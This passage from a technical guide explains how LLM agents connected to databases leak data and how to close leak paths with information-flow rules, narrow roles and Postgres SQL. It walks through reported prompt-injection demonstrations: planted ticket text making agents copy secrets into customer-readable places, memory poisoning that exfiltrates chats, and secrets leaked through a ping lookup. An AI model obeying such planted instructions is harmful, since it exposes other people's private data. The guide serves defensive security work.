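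Running each query under the asker's identity (discussed under agent permissions) would stop the salesperson's query. It would not be enough if the assistant posts its answers in a shared channel, where a manager's legitimate question could show payroll figures to everyone else. ServiceNow's agents use the asker's rights by default, but an administrator can change this, so a reviewer should check which identity each agent uses.

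Few leaks through a shared account have been publicly documented. That may be because such a leak involves no attacker and no flaw for a researcher to report, and because the person who receives the answer may not realise it contains anything private. The closest documented incident had a different cause, which is still unproven. A write-up on the bug bounty site Bugcrowd, headed *URGENT*, describes how Adam Uzonyi, an independent security researcher, was using ChatGPT for ordinary purposes when it gave him detailed information that had not come from his account or uploads.

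The bounty programme classed the report as critical and paid $2,000. The write-up suggests that data may have crossed between customers in the shared systems that run the model or retrieve documents for it, but neither the write-up nor the payment establishes this. The case is evidence that a reply can give someone another person's data without an attack, but it doesn't show how often agents with shared accounts do this.

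### Comparing the cases

None of these reports documents a theft by a real attacker. The attacks on ServiceNow, Atlassian, Gemini, GitHub, the coding agents and ChatGPT's package store were demonstrations by researchers, and Uzonyi's case was an accident. For the coding agents, PointGuard AI reports that nobody had confirmed "widespread exploitation" when the findings came out in August 2026, which does not rule out smaller attacks. As in the Supabase case, the absence of known thefts is weak evidence that none happened, and Meged's last attack left no logs.

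The demonstrations may also make the attack look easier than it is. Several come from companies that sell protection against it, and the researchers chose the accounts, the settings and the wording. The reports give little information about how often the attacks fail, apart from AppOmni's finding that the instructions work only on tools that run unattended.

In every demonstration, the agent had all three parts of the lethal trifecta, and a routine event made it read the planted text. The companies' responses depended partly on who controlled the agent and the sink. Google ran both Gemini and the calendar, and OpenAI ran both ChatGPT and the package store, so each could block the leak itself. ServiceNow and Atlassian left much of the work to customers, who decide which agents to connect and what those agents may do. Anyone who connects an agent to other companies' products should expect to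 do much of that work too.

| Case | Source | Sink | Who could read the sink | What triggered the agent | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow Now Assist | Restricted ticket | Attacker's ticket | The low-privileged user who filed it | An administrator ran an agent on the ticket | Called the behaviour intended; updated its documentation |
| Atlassian MCP server | Internal company data in Jira | Attacker's ticket | The outsider who filed it | A support engineer processed the ticket with an AI tool | Advised customers on precautions |
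| Gemini | Private meetings | New calendar event | The attacker, under some companies' calendar settings | The user asked about their schedule | Google mitigated the problem |
| GitHub MCP server | Private repositories | Public pull request | Anyone | The owner asked about open issues | None in the researchers' report |
| Coding agents on GitHub | Secrets available to an automated job | Comments on a pull request | Anyone who could see the thread | Someone opened a pull request | Anthropic patched Meged's findings and paid bounties |
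| ChatGPT package store | Victim's Gmail | Properties of a stored file | The attacker's own ChatGPT account | The victim sent an ordinary message | OpenAI shut down the store |
| ChatGPT reply to Uzonyi | Unknown, outside his account | The reply | Uzonyi | An ordinary request | The bounty programme classed it as critical and paid $2,000 |

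## Listing the leak paths in a system

A reviewer can find most leak paths before anyone attacks, and without running the model, by comparing who can read each place the agent uses. A leak path consists of a source and a sink, both open to the agent, where someone can read the sink but not the source. Finding the paths takes four lists:

1. everything the agent can read
2. everything the agent can write
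3. the reader set of each of these places, meaning everyone who may read it
4. every field that an outsider can fill in

### Making the lists

What the agent can read and write depends on its permissions, whatever job its builders had in mind. In Postgres, a query can show which tables and views a role may use (here the role is called `support_agent`):

```sql
select relname,
  has_any_column_privilege('support_agent', oid, 'select') as can_read,
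  has_any_column_privilege('support_agent', oid, 'insert, update') as can_write
from pg_class
where relkind in ('r', 'p', 'v', 'm')
  and relnamespace = 'public'::regnamespace;
```

The query covers only one schema and leaves out stored functions. Some of these functions run with their owner's rights, so they can access more than the role can. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists the interfaces to check outside the database: file access, command execution, network communication and updates to stored state.

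Software can do part of this work. *Data Leakage Prevention in Agentic Applications via Preemptive Hardening* (2026) describes an analyser that reads an application's source code and finds its agents, their tools, their use of memory and the messages they send each other. For each sink, it records the type of operation, its location in the code, the component that contains it and the data that flows into it. A language model then labels the data by category, such as personal information or credentials. These records make a good template for a review, but the reviewer still has to add the reader set by hand, because the categories don't specify who may read the data. A source-code analyser will also list a general SQL tool as a single tool, although that tool can reach every table open to its role.

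The reviewer should pair every source with every sink, including pairs that no planned task connects. *AgentRaft* (2026) points out that passing one tool's output to the next can by itself send an external sink more private data than the user intended.

A reader set should list people rather than database roles, because a role may not show who sees the data. In the Supabase demonstration, the customer never ran a query, but the company's website ran one for them and showed them the result.

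The fields that outsiders can write to include obvious ones, such as the text of a ticket, and others that staff may think of as the company's own data, such as the company name a customer typed at sign-up or the name of an uploaded file. Some security papers call these places "sources". *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) defines a source as any tool whose result may contain content an attacker controls, so a support inbox would be a source but a table of tokens would not. A review needs both a list of these places and a list of where private data is stored, and confusing the two would leave one list empty.

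Text saved in such a field may not do harm until later. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, describe an agent that saves the details of a supplier's invoice on Monday. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay it. The invoice contains an attacker's bank account number, which can do damage even if the invoice contains no instructions.

### The subset rule

Copying data from a source *s* to a sink *t* is safe only if everyone who can read *t* can already read *s*:

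readers(*t*) ⊆ readers(*s*)

If everyone who can read the sink can also read the source, copying data from the source to the sink reveals nothing they could not have looked up. Otherwise, the copy can give private data to anyone who can read the sink but not the source.

Data drawn from several sources may go only to people who can read all of them, which is the intersection of the reader sets:

readers(*t*) ⊆ readers(*s*₁) ∩ readers(*s*₂) ∩ … ∩ readers(*s*ₙ)

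Suppose an agent reads the tickets of two customers, a bakery and a garage, and summarises the complaints they have in common. Neither customer can read the other's ticket, but support staff can read both. The summary may therefore go into a staff-only note, but not into either ticket.

"Drawn from" has to cover more than copying. Suppose an outsider's ticket tells the agent to set the ticket's priority to "high" if a rival company has unpaid invoices. The outsider learns the answer from the priority, though no text from the invoices enters the ticket. Even a priority that stays at "normal" suggests that the rival has paid. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, calls this an implicit flow. In her example, a program sets *b* to 0 if *a* is 0. Someone who knows that *b* started at another value can tell from its final value whether *a* was 0, even if the program never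 changed *b*.

Almost anything in an agent's context may have influenced a write. A cautious reviewer therefore treats everything the agent has read in the session as a source for each later write.

### Bell and LaPadula's rule and Denning's lattice

The subset rule adapts one from the early 1970s, when D. Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation developed a mathematical model of a secure computer for the US Air Force. Every file had a security level, made up of a classification, such as secret, and a set of categories. Users could not read files above their own level. A further rule, called the *-property and usually summarized as "no write down", stopped programs from writing to less restricted places.

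*Secure Computer Systems* (Bell, 1974) concludes that a system must not let a program have read access to one file and write access to another with a lower security level at the same time, because the program might copy information from the first into the second. The system's records would then give the wrong level for the second file, and the system could no longer control who saw the information. The rule restricts permissions, so it applies whether or not the program ever makes the copy. Likewise, a leak path belongs in a reviewer's findings even if nobody has yet made the agent use it.

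Bell's 1974 report also relaxed the rule, letting some programs combine the two kinds of access if someone had shown that they would not mix information from different levels. It might be possible to show this for a small program with fixed behaviour, but it is hard to imagine doing so for an LLM, which processes all its inputs together.

Denning generalised the idea from military levels to any set of security classes. She wrote *A* → *B* when information in class *A* may flow into class *B*, and *A* ⊕ *B* for the class of a result computed from both. A value computed from *a*₁ to *a*ₙ may go into *b* only if

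*a*₁ ⊕ … ⊕ *a*ₙ → *b*

where each letter stands for the class of that item. She showed that under a few reasonable assumptions the classes form a lattice, which is an ordering in which any two classes have a single lowest class above them both. In one of her examples, the classes are combinations of medical, financial and criminal records. Information drawn from medical and financial records may then go only into a file marked for both.

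Reader sets have the same structure seen from the other side, since each extra restriction on a file removes readers:

| Denning's lattice | Reader sets |
|---|---|
| *A* → *B* | readers(*B*) ⊆ readers(*A*) |
| *A* ⊕ *B* | readers(*A*) ∩ readers(*B*) |
| Lowest class | everyone may read |
| Highest class | nobody may read |

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply this version to LLM agents. A label on each piece of data can list its authorised readers, and combining two pieces of data intersects the lists. (Software that enforces such rules automatically comes up under copies inside the database and limits on writing.)

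The lattice gives a reviewer two shortcuts. First, allowed flows are transitive, so if data may go from *a* to *b* and from *b* to *c*, it may also go from *a* to *c*. As long as the reader sets stay the same, a chain of safe copies can't add up to a leak, and the reviewer only has to check pairs. Second, places with identical reader sets belong to the same class, so the reviewer can compare classes instead of individual places. If 200 tables have only six different reader sets, there are 30 ordered pairs of classes to compare instead of 39,800 ordered pairs of tables.

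### A worked example with five tables

Consider an invented company whose agent can read and write five tables. For now, "customer" means customers as a group.

| Table | Who can read it | What customers can fill in |
|---|---|---|
| `tickets` | customer, support staff, developer | subject and description |
| `messages` | customer, support staff, developer | message text |
| `customers` | support staff, developer | company name, at sign-up |
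| `invoices` | developer | nothing |
| `tokens` | developer | nothing |

Each of the five tables can be the source of a copy into any of the other four, which gives 20 source-sink pairs. Applying the subset rule to each pair gives this result:

| From ↓ to → | `tickets` | `messages` | `customers` | `invoices` | `tokens` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tickets` | – | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| `messages` | safe | – | safe | safe | safe |
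| `customers` | **leak** | **leak** | – | safe | safe |
| `invoices` | **leak** | **leak** | **leak** | – | safe |
| `tokens` | **leak** | **leak** | **leak** | safe | – |

Six of the eight unsafe pairs end in `tickets` or `messages`, where the customer can read the result, so they deserve attention first. An outsider can trigger a leak through any of the six by writing a ticket, because the agent reads tickets. An agent with a narrower role would have fewer pairs.

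In the other two unsafe pairs, the agent copies invoices or tokens into `customers`, where support staff can read them. Even if the company trusts its staff, these copies can be one step in a longer leak. For example, the reviewer might allow copies from `customers` to `messages` because staff often need to tell customers which plan they are on. If the agent then writes a token into a customer's record, a later reply can reveal it to the customer. The shortcut about chains works only when every copy in the chain is safe, and here the reviewer has made an exception for an unsafe one.

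"Safe" in the table means only that nobody learns anything new. Copying a ticket into `invoices` discloses nothing, but it puts an outsider's text in a table that outsiders otherwise can't write to. An accounting agent that reads only invoices would then be exposed to any instructions injected in the ticket. The list of fields that outsiders can fill in should therefore include any field an agent may write after reading an outsider's text.

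### Leaks between rows of one table

The table-level count leaves out copies from a table into itself, because the source and destination have the same readers by definition. But rows in the same table often have different readers. The support staff and the developer can read both the bakery's ticket and the garage's, but each business can read only its own, so copying from either ticket into the other is a leak. An agent needs access only to the `tickets` table to make this copy. The count also marks `tickets` to `messages` as safe, although copying from the garage's ticket into the bakery's conversation is a leak.

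One remedy is to include two customers in the review instead of one. The bakery's tickets, the garage's tickets, the bakery's messages and the garage's messages then count as four separate places. With the three other tables, that makes seven places and 42 pairs, of which 22 are unsafe. Eight of the 22 carry one customer's data to the other, and the table-level count included none of them. Two customers are enough, because a third would only add more pairs of the same kind.

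Row-level reader sets can also rule out false alarms. The table-level count flags every copy from `invoices` to `messages`, including a reply that tells the bakery what it owes. The bakery has already received its own invoice, so the company can reasonably count it as a reader of that row. But support staff also read the bakery's messages, so the reply is safe only if the company lets them see that invoice too. Posting the same reply in the garage's ticket would still be a leak.

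Many helpdesk systems store a ticket's internal staff notes in the same table as its public replies and use a column to tell them apart. An agent that quotes an internal note in a public reply leaks data within a single ticket.

A combination of data can also need its own entry. Denning mentions a database with names in one class and salaries in another, where the owner can control the names, the salaries and the name-salary pairs separately. Someone who can read both lists may still not know who earns what unless a column connects them. The reviewer should list that column as a separate source and record who may read it.

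### Sinks that reviews overlook

The counts are accurate only if the list of sinks is complete. Reviewers tend to miss sinks that the agent writes to indirectly or that don't look like a way to share information.

| Sink | Example |
|---|---|
| Logs | The client records every query result, and a contractor who runs the logging service can search the records. |
| Error messages | An insert of private data breaks a table constraint. The database puts the rejected row in its error message, and a web page shows the message to a customer. |
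| Views | The agent writes in a staff-only `notes` column, but the view behind the customer's profile page includes that column. |
| Triggers | The agent updates a customer's record, and a trigger copies the new row into an activity feed that the customer can see. |
| File storage | The agent saves a spreadsheet of invoices in a folder where anyone with the link can open the files. |
| Search indexes | A nightly job indexes the agent's private notes, and the company's search page shows the first line of each to all staff. |
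| Agent memory | The agent remembers a discount agreed with one customer and mentions it to another. |
| Notifications | The agent comments on a ticket, and the helpdesk emails the comment to everyone copied on it, including a former supplier. |

Checking the agent's own permissions won't reveal the views and triggers that can leak data. A view can show a column to people who have no access to the underlying table. A Postgres trigger can call a function that runs with its owner's rights, so it can write to a table that the agent's role can't access. The reviewer has to start from each writable table and list the views that read it, the triggers that fire on it and the scheduled jobs that copy from it. Everyone who can read those views, or the places where the triggers and jobs write data, belongs in the table's reader set.

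Logs are easy to forget because outsiders rarely see them, but they can hold data from every source. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) lists retrieved documents, tool outputs, memory operations and messages between agents among the things a record of an agent's run may contain. By the intersection rule, only people who can read all the agent's sources should read its full log, which in the five-table example means only the developer. Restricting the log is better than not keeping one, because the company will need it to investigate a leak.

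Denning described in 1976 how error records can leak confidential data. A program with access to a confidential value could break the rules on purpose, and its owner could then work out the value from the record of aborted operations. She cites two remedies, leaving illegal operations out of the record or recording them only once they pass some limit, and notes that this makes debugging harder. A tool that blocks an agent's unsafe writes can also leak a secret if it logs the full text of each blocked message.

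Search indexes can leak secrets in the same way as file directories. Bell concluded that directories need security levels because a file's name can itself be secret, and anyone who lists an unclassified directory containing that name learns the secret without opening the file. A search index usually holds far more of a document than its name, so its readers must be limited to those allowed to read its most restricted document, unless the search page checks each user's rights before showing a result.

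An agent's memory is both a sink and a source, since the agent writes to it in one session and reads from it in another, perhaps for a different person. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack in which an untrusted document or website planted instructions in the memory of ChatGPT's Mac app. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server by hiding them in the address of an invisible image. Girrens and Wang's design stores each result with its security label, so the restrictions still apply when a later task uses it. An agent whose memory lacks such labels should have a separate memory for each group of people it serves.

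The set of people who can read a file or document can change after the agent has written to it. A tool that shares a document gives new people access to everything already in it, even though the agent adds no text. The tool-call checker in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) therefore applies the same destination check to sharing calls as to writes. Notifications can't be taken back, so if someone deletes a ticket message containing a leaked token, the copy in people's inboxes remains.

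Some tools that seem only to read data are also sinks. A web search sends the search terms to an outside company, and a request for a web page sends the page's address to whoever runs the site. Costa and colleagues cite a public web search that changes a website's visitor statistics. In another attack covered by *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, text hidden in a code file made Anthropic's Claude Code read secret keys and run `ping`, a command that tests whether a computer is reachable. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but it did not ask before running `ping`. The domain name passed to `ping` contained the secret, so looking up its address sent the secret to the attacker.

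Such a leak would not appear in the agent's replies, so *Silent Egress* (2026) measures leaks from network traffic instead. It concludes that safety tests based on output don't work against this kind of attack. A reviewer should list every tool that contacts an outside address as a sink. If the agent can choose the address, anyone could be a reader.

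## Choosing the permissions an agent runs with

Many leaks are possible only because the agent's account has more permissions than its job needs, so narrowing those permissions is often the easiest fix. A builder has four main choices.

| Choice | Leak paths it closes | Leak paths it leaves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A service role | None | All | Almost no work to set up |
| The requesting user's identity | Replies that show the user data they may not read | Copies from anything the user can read to anywhere outsiders can read | Each request has to carry the user's identity to the database |
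| Only what both the user and the agent may do | Paths that need a table or operation outside the agent's job | Paths within the job, including those between customers | Someone has to write and maintain a limit for each agent |
| A short-lived role for one task | Also paths between customers | Paths within the one task | Trusted code has to know the task in advance and create the role |

### A service role

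A service role is the quickest way to connect an agent, and many builders start with one. Immuta, which sells data-access software, says in *How to Build a Governed RAG Agent in Snowflake* that most demonstrations of AI on company data use a single service role, which gives every user the same view of the data.

The shared account also makes a leak harder to investigate. Oracle (2026) points out that all activity appears to come from one account, so the database's own log doesn't show whose request led to a query.

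*Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the shared account as one of eight weaknesses of agents that analyse databases. In one of the paper's attacks, someone adds text to the data that misstates a user's rights, and the agent acts on it. This worked in 24% to 56% of attempts on four open-source agents, but never on the commercial agents from Databricks and Google's BigQuery, which ran under their vendors' default access controls.

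The choice of model matters as well as those access controls. Changing only the model behind one open-source agent, from DeepSeek-V3.2 to Sonnet 4.6, cut the attack success rate from 24% to zero. With 25 attempts per system, the test can't separate the effect of the model from that of the access controls. A builder still has better reason to rely on permissions, because an attacker who misleads the model can't use database permissions the agent doesn't have.

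### The requesting user's identity

The agent can instead query the database as the person who asked the question. Oracle's version is part of Deep Data Security, a feature that applies access rules to rows, columns and single values. Oracle describes these steps:

1. The user signs in through the company's identity service and receives a token, a signed statement of who they are and which roles they hold.
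2. The application presents this token with its own credentials, and the identity service issues a second token for the database, in the user's name.
3. The application sends both tokens to the database.
4. The database checks them and switches on the access rules for the user's roles.

In Oracle's example, a staff table has rows for five people. Emma queries the whole table and gets only her own row. Her manager, Marvin, runs the same query and gets his own row and the rows of the two people he manages, with their social security numbers blank.

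Views can bypass the table's row rules. If an administrator gives Emma's role access to a view of the table, she sees all five rows. Oracle has a setting that applies the table's rules to views. In Postgres, the `security_invoker` option makes a view run with the rights of the person querying it.

Passing through the user's identity makes a private reply safe by the subset rule. Only the user reads the reply, so its reader set is {user}. The agent can read a source *s* only if the user can, so for every source it used:

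readers(reply) = {user} ⊆ readers(*s*)

If an agent runs with the permissions of the user who asks, its answer can use only data that user can read. This applies to charts and averages as well as copied text, even if the model obeys an injected instruction. A salesperson who asks why support costs have risen gets no payroll figures, because the salesperson's account can't read payroll.

The same argument fails for a support ticket because the customer can also read the ticket, and may not be allowed to read everything the employee can. If a developer may read the tokens and write in the ticket, an outsider's message can cause the Supabase leak even if the agent runs as the developer. An outsider's text can make the agent disclose more if the user has broader read access.

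Company roles also tend to grant more access than any one task needs. The Identity Defined Security Alliance's *When your Snowflake AI agent can query everything you can query* gives the example of an agent built for product analytics whose role also has access to financial or personnel data. Nothing in the agent stops it from answering questions about that data.

Running an agent with the user's permissions also doesn't stop the user from working out private facts from totals they're allowed to see. In an example from *Data Agents Under Attack*, one region has a single taxpayer. A user asks for the total tax of all regions, then for the total without that region, and subtracts to get that person's tax. The user could have run both queries by hand, so the agent mainly makes this faster. Such attacks succeeded in 12% of attempts on BigQuery's agent.

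The main drawback of running an agent with the requesting user's permissions is that every layer has to carry that user's identity. Many databases need a local account for each person, and someone has to keep those accounts in step with the company's identity service. Oracle cites this as a reason applications fall back on a shared account. A nightly job has no requesting user, so it needs its own account.

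### Only what both the user and the agent may do

A builder can also give the agent a limit of its own and let it do only what both the limit and the user's rights allow:

allowed = permissions(user) ∩ permissions(agent)

A developer can read the tokens, but an agent whose limit leaves out the token table can't read them for the developer. A support worker who can't read invoices can't use the agent to read them either, even if the agent's limit includes them.

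Snowflake, a cloud data platform, made such a limit generally available on 3 September 2026. *Restricted Session Scope for agents (General availability)* (2026) describes it as a privilege ceiling that never adds rights the user lacks. An administrator defines the ceiling in a session policy, a set of rules for logged-in sessions, and attaches the policy to the whole account or to particular users.

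Kawabata (2026), in *Snowflake's Restricted Session Scope is Now Generally Available*, tested the ceiling the next day with a role that could read, insert and create tables in both a production database and a sandbox. Without the ceiling, Snowflake's CoCo assistant completed all seven test statements. With it, the assistant could still read the production orders and insert into the sandbox, but Snowflake refused its attempts to insert or create a table in production. The same user, with the same role, successfully ran the refused statements by hand.

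A "read production, write to the sandbox" ceiling is a sensible way to protect production data from damage, but it also gives the agent a source and a sink. If more people can read the sandbox than the production orders, the agent can leak orders by copying them there. A reviewer should apply the subset rule to whatever the ceiling permits.

Once the ceiling is active, nothing in the session can lift it (Snowflake's *Restricted Session Scope for agents*), so an injected instruction can't either. It does have some gaps:

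- It applies only to sessions that Snowflake recognises as an agent's. Snowflake lists its own agents, those that connect through its managed MCP servers, accounts of a special agent type and sign-in integrations that an administrator has marked as agentic. A home-made agent that logs in with an employee's ordinary credentials falls outside this list.
- A policy attached to a user replaces the account-wide one, and a policy without a ceiling applies none. An administrator who gives someone a separate policy to change a timeout could therefore remove that person's ceiling by accident.
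- Blocking a role by name doesn't remove rights that another role has already inherited from it.

Kawabata also found that changing a ceiling did not affect conversations that were already open, although Snowflake's documentation says changes take effect on the next request. Anyone who tightens a ceiling during an incident should start new sessions and test that the new ceiling applies to them.

Snowflake offers two narrower versions of the same idea. With "restricted caller's rights", an administrator decides which of a caller's privileges a stored program may use. If the caller may read and insert but the administrator has allowed the program only to read, the program can't insert (Snowflake's *Restricted caller's rights*). Row and masking policies can also check whether an agent is active, so a policy can hide a sensitive column from an agent even when the user's role would normally show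 it (Snowflake's *Agent identity*).

According to Oracle's guide, a user of an agent with its own roles acquires the "combined privileges" of the user and the application. But the guide also states that an application reaches only the data its roles permit, even if the user has broader access. Oracle's access rules are additive, so a person with two roles gets everything that either one allows. A builder shouldn't assume that "combined" means "only what both may do". Testing with one user who has more rights than the agent and one who has fewer can settle the question.

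A limit set for the whole agent has to be loose enough for every ticket the agent might handle. It can keep the agent away from tokens, but if the user may read both the bakery's tickets and the garage's, the agent can still copy data from one business's tickets into the other's.

### A short-lived role for one task

To prevent leaks between customers, the database has to identify which customer the agent is working for. A program can create a database role for the agent when an employee opens a ticket, give the role access only to that ticket, and delete the role when the work is done.

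The table below applies the choices to the five-table example, assuming the developer can write to all five tables and support staff can write to the three they can read. In the last two columns, the bakery's and the garage's tickets and messages count as separate places.

| What the agent may do | Table pairs | Unsafe | Pairs with two customers | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (service role or developer's identity) | 20 | 8 | 42 | 22 |
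| What a support worker may do | 6 | 2 | 20 | 12 |
| Read everything, write only to `messages` | 4 | 3 | 12 | 10 |
| Read `tickets` and `messages`, write only to `messages` | 1 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| The same, for one ticket only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Limiting writes to `messages` removes 16 of the 20 table pairs but only five of the eight unsafe ones. The other three let the agent copy customer records, invoices and tokens into `messages`, which customers read. Limiting reads as well leaves one pair, from `tickets` to `messages`, which is safe at table level. Four paths between the bakery and the garage still remain, and checking only table pairs would not reveal them. Limiting the role to one ticket removes them.

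The following SQL creates such a role in Postgres. It assumes that `messages` marks internal staff notes in a column called `is_internal`, which is false by default.

```sql
-- What every ticket agent may do
create role ticket_agent nologin;
grant usage on schema public to ticket_agent;
grant select on tickets, messages to ticket_agent;
grant insert (ticket_id, body) on messages to ticket_agent;

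-- Which run of the agent belongs to which ticket
create schema private;
create table private.agent_runs (
  role_name  name primary key,
  ticket_id  bigint not null,
  expires_at timestamptz not null
);

create function current_ticket() returns bigint
language sql stable security definer set search_path = ''
as $$
  select ticket_id from private.agent_runs
  where role_name = session_user and expires_at > now()
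$$;

-- Which rows the agent may use
alter table tickets enable row level security;
alter table messages enable row level security;

create policy "Agent reads its ticket"
on tickets for select to ticket_agent
using ( id = (select current_ticket()) );

create policy "Agent reads public messages in its ticket"
on messages for select to ticket_agent
using ( ticket_id = (select current_ticket()) and not is_internal );

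create policy "Agent replies in its ticket"
on messages for insert to ticket_agent
with check ( ticket_id = (select current_ticket()) );
```

For each task, a trusted program then creates a login and records its ticket:

```sql
create role agent_run_5501 login password '<random>' in role ticket_agent;
insert into private.agent_runs
values ('agent_run_5501', 118, now() + interval '15 minutes');
```

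When the task ends, the program closes the agent's connection, deletes the row and drops the role. The expiry time is a fallback in case the program crashes.

The program, not the model, has to supply the ticket number, for example from the page the employee has open. If the model chose the number, an instruction in the bakery's ticket could make it choose the garage's. For the same reason, the policies look up the ticket by `session_user`, the account that logged in. Many Postgres applications store the current customer in a session setting instead, but an agent that can run arbitrary SQL can change that setting with one command. The lookup works only if each run logs in separately, so a connection pool that shares one login would break it.

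Snowflake addresses the same problem with session attributes that nobody can overwrite during an interaction. Row policies use these attributes to filter rows by customer. Snowflake's *Multi-tenancy for Cortex Agents* advises builders to test those policies outside the agent before deploying it.

Two Postgres defaults can give the ticket role more access than intended. A policy written without a `to` clause applies to every role, so a broad policy could override the ticket policies. Postgres also lets every role run a new function unless someone revokes that right, so the agent can call any functions that run with their owner's permissions. A builder should check both defaults, then log in as the role and try to read another ticket.

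The role can't see the customer's plan or renewal date, which a support agent may need. The builder can grant the role access to those columns of `customers` and add a policy that returns only the record of the customer who filed the ticket. As long as support staff are also allowed to see these details, a reply that mentions them is safe.

Some jobs, such as summarising the week's complaints, need access to more than one ticket. They require a wider role and a place for the result that only staff can read. Splitting such a job between several agents is one of the options discussed under limits on writing.

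### What read-only mode removes

Many database connections offer a read-only mode. Supabase's MCP server has one that runs all queries as a read-only Postgres user (Supabase). The agent then can't write to any table, so it can't copy data between any of the 20 table pairs in the example.

With read-only access, data can still leak through the agent's reply and its other tools. If the developer has also connected the agent to GitHub, an instruction in a ticket can make it post the tokens in a public pull request, and the only query the database runs is an ordinary `select`. Supabase (2025) wrote that prompt injection was still its "number one concern" in read-only mode. Willison (2025) called the risk "enormous" even with a read-only server.

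Read-only mode restricts which operations an agent can run but not which rows it can read, so it should be used in addition to a narrow role. It may also fail to block some writes. In Postgres, a `select` can call a function that writes with the function owner's rights. Google Cloud's MCP server for its Cloud SQL databases has a tool for read-only statements, which runs with the privileges of the signed-in database user. It also has a tool that accepts any statement, including changes to permissions (Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference*), so an agent with both tools isn't read-only.

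Builders usually have to switch read-only mode on. For Supabase, they add it to the server's web address, where they can also restrict the agent to one project and remove groups of tools. In an undated request to Supabase, a user complained that the set-up screen for connecting Claude offered neither the read-only nor the single-project option, making the official route "the least safe one". The screen may have changed since.

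### Fixed queries in place of free SQL

A builder can replace the general SQL tool with a few prewritten queries. The model then chooses a query and fills in its parameters. Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases works this way, and the database developer Vonng considers it ready for production trials, unlike servers that expose a whole database to an agent.

A fixed query can still return too much. Playbooks' *Toolbox for Databases MCP server* reproduces a sample tool that searches for hotels by name:

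```sql
select * from hotels where name ilike '%' || $1 || '%';
```

The placeholder prevents SQL injection, but if the model supplies an empty string, the pattern matches every name and the query returns the whole table. That is harmless for a table of hotels, but the same query on a table of customers would return every customer's record. A safer tool requires an exact match, lists its columns instead of using `*`, and limits how many rows it returns.

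The model also shouldn't choose the value of every tool parameter. If a tool takes a customer number, an injected instruction can get the model to enter another customer's. MCP Toolbox has "authenticated parameters", which the software fills from the user's signed identity token (Genkit's *MCP Toolbox for Databases*). This protects data when customers use the agent themselves. When an employee uses it, the token identifies the employee, so the server has to take the customer number from the open ticket.

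Oracle objects that predefined interfaces limit what an agent can do, particularly for one-off analysis, and can slow it down by adding round trips and large intermediate results. Oracle sells the alternative, but the objection is reasonable for an analyst's assistant, because nobody can list its questions in advance. It matters less for a support agent that mostly looks up tickets, plans and renewal dates, since a handful of fixed queries can do that job. The builder can run those queries under the one-ticket role, so that a mistake in a query exposes only that ticket.

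### Keeping secrets and real data away from the agent

Passwords, API keys and tokens seldom need to be in a model's context, because the tools the model calls can use them instead. For example, a tool that sends invoices through a billing service can fetch the API key from a secrets store, call the service and return only "sent". Then an instruction in a ticket can't make the agent repeat the key, provided the tool doesn't include it in an error message.

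Developers who use an agent to build software often don't need real customers' records. Supabase says its MCP server is for development and testing only, and recommends using a separate development project or a branch, which is a copy of the database's structure for trying out changes. It also warns against giving customers access to the server, because the server acts with the developer's permissions.

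A development database is safe to give an agent only if it contains no private data or working credentials. Teams often fill one by copying production, and a copied API token still works. Even with the names removed, a copy may identify people through their invoices or the text of their messages. Invented data avoids both problems, though it may miss the unusual cases that cause bugs. An agent that answers real customers has to work with real data, so it needs a role with narrow permissions instead.

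### When the server's own checks fail

Fixed queries and read-only filters often run in the MCP server, so they work only if its code does. In 2026 the security company Akamai reported on a review of about 300 official MCP servers, which it carried out with an automated, AI-supported tool. It described flaws in three:

| Server | What the server failed to check | What an attacker could do | Response |
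|---|---|---|---|
| Apache Doris | The database name, which it pasted in front of the query. Its validator examined only the first part of the result. | Run any command on the database | Apache issued a patch about a month after Akamai's report |
| Apache Pinot | Who was calling, when the server ran over HTTP. Its validator checked only that a query began with `SELECT`. | Read any table without logging in | StarTree, which maintains the server, added an optional login within two weeks |
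| Alibaba RDS | Who was calling its table-search tool | Retrieve table names and structures without logging in | Alibaba declined to fix it |

The Pinot flaw received the highest possible severity score, 10.0. The new login makes it less serious, but Akamai says the weak query check is still in the code. The Doris server's developers had written a layered security check that gave each user a clearance level and validated each query, but one parameter bypassed all of it.

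Akamai reports flaws in three servers out of 300, but it doesn't say that the rest are safe, and it regards the three as examples of a wider problem. It advises server developers to authenticate callers, validate every parameter and give the server's database account as few privileges as possible. Limiting the account's privileges still works when the other measures fail. If the Doris server had logged in with an account that could read only two tables, the attacker's commands would have reached only those two.

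## Blocking copies between tables inside the database

Some agents need both the source and the sink for their work, so narrower permissions can't close the path between them. Suppose a support agent investigates broken integrations. It has to read `integration_tokens` to compare a stored token with the one in an error log, and it has to write to `support_messages` to tell the customer what went wrong. In Postgres, the job takes two grants:

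```sql
grant select on integration_tokens to support_agent;
grant insert on support_messages to support_agent;
```

Each grant names a role, an operation and one table. The owner can't add a third grant that keeps tokens out of messages, because `grant` can't connect a table the agent reads with a table it writes. Row-level security can't make that connection either, as the Supabase leak showed.

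A flow policy can block copies between tables. Researchers have built databases that enforce such policies by labeling rows and, more recently, by checking which rows contributed to a result.

### Labels on rows

*Decentralized information flow control for databases* (Schultz, 2012) argued that databases hold data about many people but offer no practical tools for protecting those people from each other, so applications have to do it. *IFDB* (Schultz and Liskov, 2013) described a modified version of PostgreSQL that provides this protection itself.

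IFDB uses decentralised information flow control, in which both data and programs carry labels made up of tags. Suppose the owner of the token table puts the tag `token` on every row. A program that reads one of those rows must then carry the tag too, and it can't write to any place that lacks the tag. It can release the data only if someone with authority over the tag agrees, which is called declassification. The owners of the data can create and remove tags themselves, whereas in older designs only a central security officer could.

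In the Supabase leak, the agent's program would have carried the `token` tag after reading the table, so the database would have blocked it from writing its message where the customer could read it. The block would work however the message was worded and however many statements the agent used, because the tag is attached to the program.

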